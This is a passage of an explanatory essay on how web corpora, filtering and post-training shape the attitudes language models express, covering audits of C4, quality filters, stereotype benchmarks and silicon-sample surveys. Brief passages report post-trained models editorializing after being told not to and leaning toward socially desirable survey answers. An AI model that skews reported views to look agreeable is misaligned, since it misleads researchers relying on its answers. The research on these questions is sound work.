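In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited C4, a corpus that Google researchers made from the April 2019 crawl. C4 kept 156 billion of the crawl's 1.4 trillion English tokens. Its largest source was a website of patents. In a sample of 175,000 pages, 51.3 percent were hosted in the United States. The number hosted in India was 3.4 percent of the US number, and the number hosted in Nigeria was 0.03 percent of it, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is only a rough guide to where authors are, since a Nigerian business may rent space on an American server.

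C4's makers dropped every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. Bender and colleagues criticized this list for removing pages LGBTQ people wrote for each other. Dodge and colleagues compared the corpus with and without this filter, using a program trained on tweets and census data to estimate dialect. They estimated that the filter had removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. Only about 31 percent of the removed documents were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law or same-sex marriage.

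The dialect figures are less reliable than they look. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used the same program on C4 and had three native speakers of African American Language check a sample of the documents it classed as dialect. They found features of the dialect in fewer than half, and in only 23 percent of those the program scored as most likely to be dialect. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or of rappers' names. The list of bad words may therefore have removed a lot of spam misclassified as dialect, and 42 percent is not a reliable estimate of how much Black writing C4 lost. Still, when Deas and colleagues ran 16 newer filters on web text, 13 were more likely to remove documents classed as African American than documents classed as White mainstream English.

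### Whose writing the filters prefer

Many developers also use quality filters, which are trained to distinguish text the developers consider good from ordinary web pages. For GPT-3, OpenAI's examples of good text were Wikipedia, books and pages Reddit users had linked to. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas.

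Each of these effects was small. Doubling local home values raised a school's average score by about one percentage point, as did a 14-point increase in the share of people living in urban areas. All the school and neighbourhood characteristics together accounted for 14 percent of the variation between schools. The topics students wrote about mattered more. Opinion articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, which is a problem for studying attitudes because people often state their opinions in the first person. The filter also scored news from unreliable outlets as highly as news from reliable ones.

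Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, studied who runs the websites by collecting 10.3 million sites with an "about" page and extracting what the owners said about their work and location. They then ran ten filters on another page from each site. A filter like GPT-3's placed 38 percent of pages from news correspondents' sites in the top tenth of scores and 33 percent of pages from home inspectors' sites in the bottom tenth. A neutral filter would have placed about 10 percent in each. One program for detecting English was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, partly because it handled mixed-language pages poorly.

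Individuals' pages did better than organizations' on all ten filters, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the filters to prefer the polished writing of organizations. The difference was not large for one common set of rules, which removed 25.9 percent of individuals' pages and 28.3 percent of organizations'. They also found no significant link between a country's scores and its GDP. These filters seem to favour topics and styles more than groups of people, and how a group fares depends on what it writes about.

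### What developers do now

Developers have changed their methods in the several years since GPT-3 and C4. OLMo 3 began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. The developers used simple rules to remove 84.6 percent of them, then removed exact copies, which made up 67 percent of the remainder. Removing copies makes training more efficient, but it also discards some evidence about attitudes, because a text that thousands of people reposted now counts once.

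Ettinger and colleagues then trained a new quality filter. Its examples of good text were Reddit answers that explain things in simple terms, plus three collections of chatbot instructions and conversations. An angry post may score badly by this standard even if it expresses its writer's attitude accurately. The developers also gave more weight to topics like science and software. To illustrate how their weighting can work, they describe removing the worst 40 percent of pages and including the best 5 percent seven times. If the remaining 55 percent appeared once, the best 5 percent would make up 35 / (35 + 55), or 39 percent, of the resulting text.

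Other developers have a language model grade the text. Under the instructions in *TBDFiltering* (2026), conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and hate speech count as signs of low quality. This is sensible for a chatbot, but it selects text partly by the attitudes in it, so the corpus can no longer be used to measure how common those attitudes were. The grader's quirks also affect which text is kept. According to *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), GPT-4o mini sometimes marked "shut up" as toxic.

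Some developers also change the wording. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German corpus in which a model rephrased pages that nearly met the standard for educational quality, and *ReScraper* (2026) evaluates cleaning systems that may rewrite a web page as prose. Rewriting may preserve the facts on a page, but it is easier to lose the tone and word choice used to detect attitudes with embeddings. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) instead changes whose writing is included, because it contains only public-domain and openly licensed text.

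The newest audit suggests that lists of bad words still flag text about some groups more than others. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four filters on English sentences that mention people's gender or origin. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, C4's list flagged 76.8 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. These figures exclude sentences that no filter flagged, so they do not show how much text about either group a filter would remove overall. Two students who reviewed a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged.

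Current corpora are no closer to a sample of the public than C4 was, because their developers aim to build useful models. Deas and colleagues found the least African American Language in a corpus filtered for educational value, where it appeared in 0.0009 percent of documents, compared with 0.18 percent in the most lightly filtered corpus. Both figures are rough because a program identified the dialect, but they differ by a factor of about 200.

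### Writing a view and holding it

Even a complete copy of the web would overrepresent people who write a lot. Suppose that a proportion p of people hold a view, and that they write w times as much as everyone else. Their share of the text is

(p × w) / (p × w + 1 − p)

If 20 percent of people hold a view and each writes five times as much as other people, they produce 56 percent of the text, since (0.2 × 5) / (0.2 × 5 + 0.8) = 0.56. This share does not depend on the size of the corpus, so collecting more text in the same way does not reduce the error. Giving a model the backstories of real survey respondents can correct the mix of people, but only if the model has learned how each kind of person answers.

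Real web text comes mostly from a small share of sites. In an open copy of the Reddit-linked pages used to train GPT-2, Gururangan and colleagues found that 1 percent of domains supplied 75 percent of the documents, and that the largest sources were British and American news organizations. Organizations also ran about three quarters of the websites in the AboutMe dataset. A company's page about its kitchens shows what the company hopes will sell, but may show nothing about what its copywriter thinks.

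Native speakers who worked with Deas and colleagues thought that 51 percent of C4 documents with features of African American Language were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those did not look human-written, and others came from corporate social media accounts imitating the style to advertise. About 12 percent of the C4 documents that the program classed as African American shared long phrases with hip-hop lyrics, in which performers often play a character.

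Writers can also repeat a view they reject. The sentence "women can't drive" might come from a bigot, a character in a novel, a politician quoted in a newspaper or an essay attacking the stereotype. An embedding brings "women" and "can't drive" closer together in all four cases. A modern language model can distinguish them better because it also learns from the surrounding words, such as "it is a myth that". But the researcher still has to know which context is the right one and write a prompt that leads the model to it.

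The mix of publishers can change the result too. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in paragraphs of C4 that mentioned Jewish or Arab people. The share of positive words was 7.5 percentage points higher for "Jewish" than for "Arab" in the whole corpus, 4.5 points higher in *New York Times* articles, and no different in Al Jazeera articles. The 7.5-point gap is therefore specific to C4's mix of publishers. A model trained on C4 showed the same preference. It may have learned this from the corpus, but only experiments that remove a source from the corpus could confirm that.

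Someone who reads biases as a record of attitudes has two reasonable replies. First, an unrepresentative sample can still give the right answer if the people in it answer as everyone else would. Bloggers and non-bloggers presumably agree that flowers are nicer than wasps, but they may well disagree about immigration. Second, publishers and advertisers want an audience, so they have a reason to write what their audience already believes. Their text is therefore some evidence about readers, though mostly about the readers they want to reach.

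### What writers leave out

Reporting bias, writers' habit of leaving out what everyone knows, distorts the text further. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, pointed out that texts mention murder more often than blinking.

Colours make a good test because people can say what colour things are. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik et al., 2021) asked people about the typical colours of 521 common objects and compared their answers with word counts and language models' answers. Word counts can mislead because writers have more reason to mention that a banana is green than that it is yellow. The models' answers were closer to these misleading counts than to people's answers. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people's answers.

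Larger models partly overcame the problem. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) found that models such as GPT-3 and PaLM came much closer to human judgements of typical colour than small models did. The larger models may have inferred these colours from indirect evidence, such as descriptions of ripe fruit.

This is only partly encouraging for attitudes. Nearly everyone agrees on the colour of bananas, and textbooks and children's books state it. An opinion that people share but never discuss may leave much less indirect evidence. Researchers could also check the colours against human answers, but people usually consult a model about attitudes because no such answers exist.

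### Age and gender on the web and in the census

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, compared the ages of women and men online with official figures. According to the US census, women and men in the workforce have been about the same age since 2009, but in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, women were younger. Across industries, the age gap in Google Images correlated only weakly with the real one (0.13). In production and in services, women were older than men on average in every census year examined, but younger in the images.

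Text shows a similar pattern, although the researchers could compare only the images with the census. In GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, the more strongly a social category such as "intern" or "banker" was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with older age (a correlation of 0.87). Nature Asia describes another test, in which ChatGPT wrote roughly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations and made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average.

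These biases cannot simply reflect the workforce, but they do not necessarily reflect what people believe either. Some of the images show celebrities whose real ages are public, and on the film site IMDb the women were 6.5 years younger than the men. Because these ages are known and not guessed, the gap comes from which women become famous and which pictures of them appear online. It may therefore reflect the preferences of casting directors and editors more than those of the public.

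Guilbeault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 459 Americans, in which searching Google for images of occupations strengthened people's tendency to imagine women as younger. This complicates any later comparison with a survey, because when web content and public opinion agree, the content may have reflected the opinion or helped to create it. The difference doesn't matter to a researcher who only wants to know what people think today, but a corpus is weaker as independent evidence of an opinion if web content helped to create that opinion.

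### Which countries the answers resemble

Researchers can also investigate whose attitudes a model has learned by giving it an international survey and seeing which country's answers are closest to its own. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) found that GPT's answers were most like those of people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the model's, with a correlation of −0.70.

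In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found that the default answers of a model from Anthropic were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking the model to answer as someone from another country moved its answers closer to that country's, but the new answers sometimes reflected stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably bring the answers closer to those of its speakers.

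*Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) compared responses from five versions of GPT with survey data from 107 countries and territories. The values expressed in the responses resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. With the newer models, naming a country in the prompt brought the responses closer to that country's survey data for most countries.

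The results fit what the audits found about the origins of web text. However, they do not show that the corpus is responsible, because developers had also post-trained these models, often with the help of American staff or contractors. A model that is closest to Americans may also still be far from them, since one country will be the nearest even if the model is far from all of them.

### Text that no person wrote

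Machine-written text was already part of C4 in 2019. More than a tenth of its patents came from offices that require a language other than English, and many of these were machine translations. Chatbots have since added much more machine-written text to the web. *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), by the marketing firm Graphite, gives one of the best-known estimates, based on running a commercial detector on 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl. The detector classified about half of newly published articles as AI-written by late 2024, and the share then stayed roughly level until the sample ended in May 2025.

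That figure covers articles, so it is weak evidence about forums or personal pages, and it depends on a detector that sometimes misclassifies both human and AI text. It also measures what people publish, not what ends up in a corpus. Filters may remove much of the AI text as spam, or they may select for it if, like OLMo 3's, they were trained on chatbot conversations as examples of good text.

The effect of AI-written text on inferences about people is easy to calculate if one knows its share of the corpus. Suppose that 60 percent of human-written articles on a topic and 80 percent of AI-written ones favour some policy. If each kind makes up half of the corpus, 70 percent of all the articles favour it. A researcher who sees only the 70 percent figure can't recover the 60 percent figure without knowing which articles people wrote.

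AI text also makes models less independent of each other as evidence, because newer models learn from articles that older chatbots wrote. Researchers studying what people think may therefore do better with an older crawl, although its opinions will also be older. OLMo 3's web pages run to the end of 2024, when AI articles were already common.

### What would settle the dispute

Audits can show which websites, topics and dialects a corpus contains, but not how much its attitudes differ from the public's. To measure that, researchers would need a corpus whose authors had also answered a survey. AboutMe comes closest, since it links millions of websites to their owners' self-descriptions. But Lucy and colleagues did not measure attitudes, and most of the owners were organizations.

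A better study would start with a random sample of adults, survey them, and ask permission to collect everything they publish, including posts that Common Crawl cannot reach. For each attitude, the researchers would then have four numbers: the average in the whole sample (P), the average among those who write (W), the average expressed in the text (T), and the estimate from a model trained on the text (M). The model's error splits into three parts:

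M − P = (M − T) + (T − W) + (W − P)

Suppose 40 percent of the sample and 45 percent of the writers support a policy, 60 percent of the text expresses support, and the model's estimate of support is 55 percent. The estimate is 15 points too high. The difference between the writers and the sample adds 5 points, the difference between the text and the writers' views adds 15, and training subtracts 5. Training therefore offsets part of the error, most of which arises because supporters write more than opponents or because some writers express support they don't hold.

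If the last two parts were small for most attitudes, web text would be a good record of public opinion, and the next question would be what training does to it. If they were large but stable from topic to topic, researchers could estimate them once and correct for them. If they were large and unpredictable, a corpus would be evidence about the people who publish, but researchers couldn't safely use it to infer what the public thinks. Comparing regions, as van Loon and colleagues did with tweets, can't distinguish these cases, because the people who tweet in a city may not be the people who answer its surveys.

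## What training keeps, loses and adds

Even if web text matched public opinion exactly, a model trained on it might not. Training could lose some of the text's associations, exaggerate others or add new ones. Researchers can test for this by changing the corpus, training again and checking whether the biases change too.

### Changing the corpus

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, studied *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. Using the WEAT, they found that science words were closer to male words and arts words to female words, with an effect size of 1.14. They then asked how much each article contributed to this bias:

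contribution = bias with the whole corpus − bias without the article

Training a new embedding for each of more than a million articles would take far too long, so the researchers estimated the second term. Their embedding algorithm starts from a table of how often each pair of words occurs close together. Removing an article subtracts its counts from the table, and they calculated roughly how far this would move each word's vector. To check the estimates, they removed whole sets of articles and trained new embeddings. The estimated and actual changes matched almost perfectly, with an r² of at least 0.985 in every setup.

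In this corpus of *Times* articles and a smaller one from Wikipedia, removing sets of documents chosen for their estimated contribution to the bias changed it significantly in 38 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 36 for random sets. Removing the 10,000 *Times* articles that contributed most, less than 1 percent of the corpus, cut the effect size in a second type of embedding from 1.35 to 0.11.

The bias therefore came from a small part of the text. Most of the articles responsible did not express opinions. Many, including obituaries, described the work of male scientists and engineers, and one listed new members of an academy of sciences, nearly all of them men. An article about the obstacles women face in astronomy reduced the bias. A list of academy members is evidence of who receives scientific honours, but it is little evidence of what the journalist or the readers thought of women.

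Brunet and colleagues also found a weakness in the WEAT. Many of the articles that most affected the score contained "astronomy" or "hers", each the rarest word in its list, and removing articles moved the vectors of rare words most. Removing 0.07 percent of the articles reversed the direction of the bias, so anyone who took the original score as the newspaper's view of women in science would have been relying heavily on about a thousand articles.

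Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, ran similar experiments on small language models that learn from about 100 million words, roughly what a child may have encountered by age 13. When they added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word, the trained model became less biased. Adding the same number of random duplicates had little effect. Removing toxic sentences also reduced bias more than removing an equal number of harmless ones. These comparisons show that the content of the edits caused most of the change. Having another language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely helped surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriting introduced that model's own biases.

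Models can also pick up political leanings from text. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, trained models further on partisan text and measured their leanings on a social and an economic scale. The models picked up the polarization in the text, and it carried over into hate-speech and misinformation detectors built on them. The study does not show that an ordinary web corpus is the source of the leanings people notice in chatbots.

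In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small model only on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen and George Eliot. They then used sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's internal activity into simpler parts, to look for units that respond to particular themes. The most prominent themes were gender and kinship. That fits the novels, but the researchers chose all 11 themes they tested because those themes recur in these books. Running the same test on a model trained on different texts, such as sea stories, would show how much of the result is due to the corpus.

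### When stereotypes appear

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured bias in much larger models across more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Their two main benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, consist of pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" instead of "lazy". The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, after adjusting for length. A score of 50 is supposed to mean no overall preference.

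In OLMo 2 1B, a small predecessor of OLMo 3, the score rose most sharply in the first 130,000 training steps, about 6.8 percent of pretraining. It then stayed roughly level through the rest of pretraining and post-training. The model's general ability to predict language also improved quickly during those early steps. Yahia and colleagues suggest that stereotypes are common word combinations, so a model picks them up while learning to write fluently.

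To test this explanation, they compared the model's preferences with word counts from its own corpus, using pointwise mutual information, or PMI. For two words u and v,

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))]

The numerator is how often the words occur near each other, here within 40 words, and the denominator is how often they would if they were unrelated. A PMI of 0 means the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and a PMI of 1 means twice as often. For each pair of sentences, the researchers subtracted the group's PMI with the counter-stereotypical word from its PMI with the stereotypical word.

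Suppose "Italy" occurs near "lazy" 40 times and near "diligent" 10 times, while "lazy" occurs 20,000 times in the corpus and "diligent" 10,000 times. The frequency of "Italy" and the size of the corpus cancel out, so the difference in PMI is

log₂ [(40 / 20,000) / (10 / 10,000)] = log₂ 2 = 1

"Italy" occurs near "lazy" four times as often as near "diligent", but half of that difference arises because "lazy" is a more common word. Correcting for word frequency addresses part of the problem that van Loon and colleagues found in embeddings, where rare names appeared to be disliked. Yahia and colleagues also controlled separately for word frequency and sentence length.

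Before training, the difference in PMI was unrelated to the model's preferences. From step 2,000 onward, sentence pairs with stronger stereotypes in the corpus tended to show stronger stereotyped preferences in the model, both in OLMo 2 and in Pythia, an older family of open models. The relationship lasted through post-training in OLMo 2. This is only a correlation, and the PMI counts, which use a 40-word window, include passages that reject the stereotype. But together with the corpus-editing experiments, it is good evidence that much of a model's stereotyping comes from its training text. Earlier work cited by Yahia and colleagues also traces cognitive biases mainly to pretraining.

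Benchmark scores need careful interpretation because they can partly reflect the test itself. Before it had seen any text, OLMo 2 1B scored 21 percent on the CrowS-Pairs religion questions and 57 percent on those about gender. An untrained model can't have absorbed any stereotypes, so these scores must come from the wording of the sentences or the way the test compares them. After 20,000 training steps, the religion score had roughly doubled to 41 percent. Without the starting score, that result could be misread as evidence that the model resists religious stereotypes.

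### The same corpus, different models

Models trained on the same corpus can have different biases, so a model does not simply record its corpus. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's initial weights and the order in which it sees the text. Overall scores on two bias tests were similar, varying by 3.9 percentage points on CrowS-Pairs and 2.9 on StereoSet. But scores for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

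That category has only 72 pairs, so the whole range is a difference of 14 pairs. In ten sets of 72 coin tosses, the highest and lowest shares of heads would typically be about 18 percentage points apart. A researcher with only one of these models could have found a slight preference against stereotypes about appearance or a strong preference for them, depending on a random number unrelated to what anyone wrote.

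The researchers also compared 25 models trained with the same seed on different corpora or mixtures, including C4. Overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52.0 to 59.8 percent, about twice the range across seeds. For physical appearance, however, scores varied by 15.3 points across the 25 models, less than they did across ten seeds. The comparison is rough because the models in the two experiments differed in size, but it suggests that the benchmark detects differences between web corpora poorly, at least for small categories.

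Removing particular sources also had inconsistent effects. Without Reddit, gender scores moved closer to 50 on both benchmarks, but race scores moved in opposite directions. A mixture of 75 percent one corpus and 25 percent another scored higher on StereoSet than either corpus alone, and quality filters raised the score for one corpus and lowered it for another. Only one model was trained on each corpus, so some of these differences may be due to the random seed. It would be unwise to conclude from this that Reddit users are more or less racist than other people who write online.

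The bias measured in the ten Pythia models also depends on the benchmark. On stereotypes about religion, they averaged 38 percent on CrowS-Pairs and 64 percent on StereoSet. All ten scored below 50 on the first benchmark and above 60 on the second. The models and corpus were the same, so the difference comes from the tests.

### What post-training changes

Developers use post-training to make models less offensive, so it might also remove stereotypes. Yahia and colleagues tested this by comparing three small models before and after post-training. For each model, they measured how much more probable stereotyped sentences were than their counterparts, using the average difference in log-probability per token. The table shows how much this difference changed.

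| Model | Gender | Race | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | +8.1% | −2.6% | +14.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +2.2% | −4.0% | +9.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.4% | −1.8% | −8.9% |

Most of these changes are too small to distinguish from zero. The other three, for gender and profession in OLMo 2 and for profession in Qwen2.5, are all increases.

The researchers also looked at how the models produce these preferences. They scrambled a model's internal representation of the group word, such as "Italy", which weakened the preference, then restored the original activity at one point and measured how much of the preference returned. In the post-trained model, activity copied from the base model restored the preference about as well as the post-trained model's own activity did. On a scale where 1 is full recovery, the two results differed by at most 0.024 at the point compared. Post-training seems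 to have left the learned stereotype largely in place.

Studies of the opinions models express find much larger changes. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) compared nine models' answers with those of American survey respondents. The base models were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views, while OpenAI's post-trained models were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier Americans.

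Lyman and colleagues tested base and post-trained versions of six models. They described a person, such as a gay man or a Republican, told the model whether that person liked, disliked or felt neutral about another group, and asked for the person's opinion of the group. About a third of the base models' answers contained something negative, compared with 9 percent of the post-trained models' answers. The person disliked the group in a third of the prompts, so the base models were roughly following instructions. The post-trained models gave an opinion that fitted the description nearly 20 percentage points less often than the base models, even though the researchers had told them not to editorialize.

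The difference in negativity disappeared when the question was about cargo shorts instead of a social group. Post-training therefore does not make all answers more positive by the same amount, so a researcher could not use its effect on opinions about shorts to correct opinions about Muslims.

In a second study, Lyman and colleagues repeated the task in which people choose four words to describe each party's supporters. The base models' lists were already less extreme in tone than those of real respondents, and post-training moved them further away. Both people and base models were more negative about Republicans than about Democrats, but post-training greatly reduced this difference in the models. A chatbot that describes both parties politely therefore gives a false picture of American opinion.

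### Whether the measures explain the difference

These findings can all be true because the studies measured different things. Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities of two given sentences, while Lyman and colleagues examined what models wrote when they could write anything, including a refusal.

Suppose a base model completes a prompt with a stereotype 6 percent of the time and with its opposite 3 percent. After post-training, the model gives a cautious reply in most cases, and these rates fall to 0.6 and 0.3 percent. The stereotype is still twice as likely as its opposite, so a test that measures the ratio would find no change, but someone reading the answers would see one tenth as many stereotypes.

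Multiple-choice tests can also hide a bias when a model favors certain answer letters. Yahia and colleagues found that two of the OLMo 2 models did so strongly, even after post-training. Because the benchmark spreads stereotyped answers evenly over the letters, a model that nearly always chose B would appear unbiased.

The different measures probably don't fully explain the two studies' different results. The studies also used models of different sizes and families, and a stereotype about Italians differs from an opinion about Republicans. Gadhia and colleagues found that post-training made OLMo 3 write about women more often, which shows that post-training can change a model's associations as well as how politely it responds. The cleanest test would apply both measures to the same topics and the same pairs of models.

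### Covert associations and overt answers

Some researchers have come close to such a test by asking models about a group directly and then looking for the same attitude indirectly. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) did this for African American English. When asked directly, the models described African Americans fairly positively. When given only a person's writing, with no mention of race, they judged people who used the dialect harshly, and this affected their hypothetical decisions about those people.

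Since 1933, American psychologists have asked people which adjectives describe Black Americans, so the researchers could compare the models with several generations. The models' hidden associations were more negative than any human stereotypes recorded in these studies, and closest to those from before the civil rights movement. This is weak evidence that the models preserved the attitudes of the 1930s, because web text contains far more writing from recent decades and the two tests differed. The psychologists named the group, which gave people a chance to hide their prejudice, whereas the models were given only the dialect. A better comparison would have people today judge the same texts without being told the writers' race.

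*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) turned the Implicit Association Test into prompts. The original test measures how quickly people press keys, which a model can't do, so the prompt asks the model to pair words from a list with groups. It uses the words "black" and "white" in place of the original test's Black and White faces. Models that appeared unbiased when asked directly still made stereotyped pairings. According to *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025), the results correlate strongly with bias measured in embeddings, which supports the idea that both methods detect associations learned from text.

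The test is useful in people partly because it leaves them little time to deliberate. But many current models reason before they answer, and *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning reduces some implicit biases but not others. A model's score can therefore change when reasoning is turned on or off, even though its training corpus stays the same.

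The indirect test doesn't allow "neither" as an answer, so a model must use whatever association it has, however weak, and calling the result its real attitude would go too far. The forced choice is useful for studying the corpus, but the model's direct answer may be closer to what people would say in a survey, because people also hold back views they think others will dislike.

### Socially desirable answers

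People often give survey answers that make them look good, and models apparently do this even more. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) had models answer as 5,441 imaginary Americans and compared the answers with the American National Election Studies. On government spending to help people pay for health insurance, for instance, they counted "increase" as the desirable answer. Across ten sensitive questions, the models leaned toward the desirable answers more than real respondents did. Since those respondents may also have answered to look good, the models could be even further from people's private views.

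Post-training is an obvious possible cause of the models' apparent preference for socially desirable answers, but all three models in the study had gone through it, so there was no base model for comparison. The corpus could also contribute, because people who publish under their own names have reasons to sound respectable. On every question with a clearly desirable answer, that answer was also the more left-leaning one, so some of the apparent preference may be a political leaning.

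Asking what "this respondent" would think instead of what "you" think reliably reduced the lean toward desirable answers in two of the three models. The respondents' described politics stayed the same, which is some evidence against a purely political explanation of the lean. Other wording changes, such as asking the model to be sincere, showed no consistent benefit. Chapala and colleagues found that most of the average improvements from rewording might not carry over to other questions, so no standard phrase can be relied on to remove the lean from a post-trained model's answers.

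### Associations and decisions

A bias might seem more like an attitude if it affected what a model does. The dialect study found such effects, and *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* reports that implicit associations predict models' decisions, but a newer study found otherwise.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight recent models with Chilean surnames, some of which are associated with the country's elite. The study measured this association by requiring each model to divide 100 points among possible levels of social status for a surname. A second version of the task let the model decline to guess. The models then scored applicants for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid whose applications were identical except for the surname.

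| Model | Extra high-status points for elite over common surnames | Guessed status of elite surnames when free to decline | Effect on decisions, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 100% | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 100% | 0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | 0% | −0.049 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 5% | 0.095 |

GPT-5.4 Mini never guessed an elite surname's status when it could decline, but it distinguished strongly between elite and other surnames when it had to answer. The association between surname and status did not produce a clear advantage for applicants with elite surnames in any of the eight models. The largest effect, about a tenth of a standard deviation, came from Llama 4 Maverick, which had one of the weakest associations.

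Across the eight models, the correlation between association and effect on decisions was 0.20. With so few models, the data are compatible with true correlations from about −0.6 to 0.8, so this figure alone is weak evidence. Across 80 combinations of model and surname pair, the correlation was 0.07. The effect on decisions was also close to zero in nearly every model, which makes its size hard to predict from any measure.

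These results differ from those of the dialect study, perhaps because the applications included four kinds of relevant evidence, whereas the dialect study gave models little besides a person's way of writing. Stereotypes are less useful to a model that has good evidence. But employers in the résumé experiment also had evidence and still favoured European American names, so the surname results may tell us more about how models make decisions than about how Chileans do. A model could have learned from Chilean writing who the elite are without treating them as Chilean employers would.

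### From a released model back to its corpus

A stereotype in a released model is fairly good evidence that the training corpus contained it, especially if developers tried to remove it from the model. The absence of a stereotype is much weaker evidence that the corpus lacked it. Suppose a post-trained model would show a stereotype with probability 0.4 if it was in the corpus and 0.04 if it was not. Starting from even odds, seeing the stereotype raises the probability that it was in the corpus to 91 percent, but not seeing it lowers the probability only to 38 percent.

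A chatbot's polite opinions are weaker evidence about human populations, because post-training would probably make it speak well of immigrants whatever its corpus contained. Biases that post-training might have added, such as OLMo 3's preference for female workers, are also weaker evidence.

The calculation treats a single model as a reliable measurement, but the ten Pythia models show that it is not. A researcher should use several models, preferably base models trained on different corpora and with different seeds. On StereoSet, for example, gender scores stayed between 62.8 and 67.5 percent across the ten seeds and between 64.3 and 69.8 percent across the 25 corpora. Chance or the peculiarities of one corpus are unlikely to explain such consistent scores, though a flaw in the benchmark could affect every model. The physical-appearance scores do not support the same conclusion.

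When developers publish the corpus, researchers can also search it for the association and check whether it comes from people's opinions, quotations or lists of award winners. They can't learn this from a bias score. For most commercial models, researchers have neither the corpus nor the base model, so they can't tell whether a chatbot's opinion came from web text or from the people who trained it to answer.

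## Whether model answers vary as people's answers do

Researchers who can't inspect a commercial model's training data can still compare its answers with those of real people. Matching the average answer is easier than matching the differences between groups. Regular churchgoers, for example, answer some questions differently from people who never attend, and pensioners answer others differently from students. If a model has learned a population's attitudes, it should show roughly the same differences when prompted with descriptions of these people.

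Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machine Bias* that models' answers do not vary as people's do. In their view, most of the errors models make in opinion surveys do not reflect the views of any human group. If they are right, the question of whose attitudes a model has learned may have no answer.

### Errors that follow no group

Boelaert and colleagues found that models' answers on a topic were often far from people's and varied little from one kind of person to another. The direction of the error also changed unpredictably between topics and between models, a pattern they named machine bias. They agree with critics of silicon samples that models can't replace survey respondents, but they think the critics have the wrong reason. Critics usually suspect that models favour the views of some groups, such as well-educated liberals, in which case the answers would at least be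 informative about those groups.

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, rebuilt the experiment from the original materials. The human answers came from three waves of the World Values Survey in five countries. Respondents had answered questions about their happiness, their position between left and right, how often they attended religious services, and whether they trusted other people. Boelaert and colleagues sorted them by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. This produced 687 groups, or cells, for three of the questions and 639 for political ideology. They then gave each model an interview-style description of a person from each cell, followed by the survey question.

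They measured the gap between two sets of answers with the earth mover's distance, another name for the Wasserstein distance that Arif Khan and colleagues used. Here they divided it by the length of the scale, so it runs from 0 to 1. For a question with K ordered options, it is

distance = (|P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … + |Pₖ₋₁ − Qₖ₋₁|) / (K − 1)

P₁ is the share of people who chose the first option, P₂ the share who chose the first or second, and so on. The Qs are the corresponding shares for the model. Suppose 20 percent of people say they are unhappy, 50 percent fairly happy and 30 percent very happy, while the model always answers "fairly happy". The first two cumulative shares are 0.2 and 0.7 for people, and 0 and 1 for the model. The distance is (0.2 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.25.

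The same measure shows how much groups differ from each other. On the happiness question, the typical distance between two survey cells was 0.115. For Mixtral-8x7B, one of the original models, it was 0.033, so the model's answers varied about 29 percent as much as people's did.

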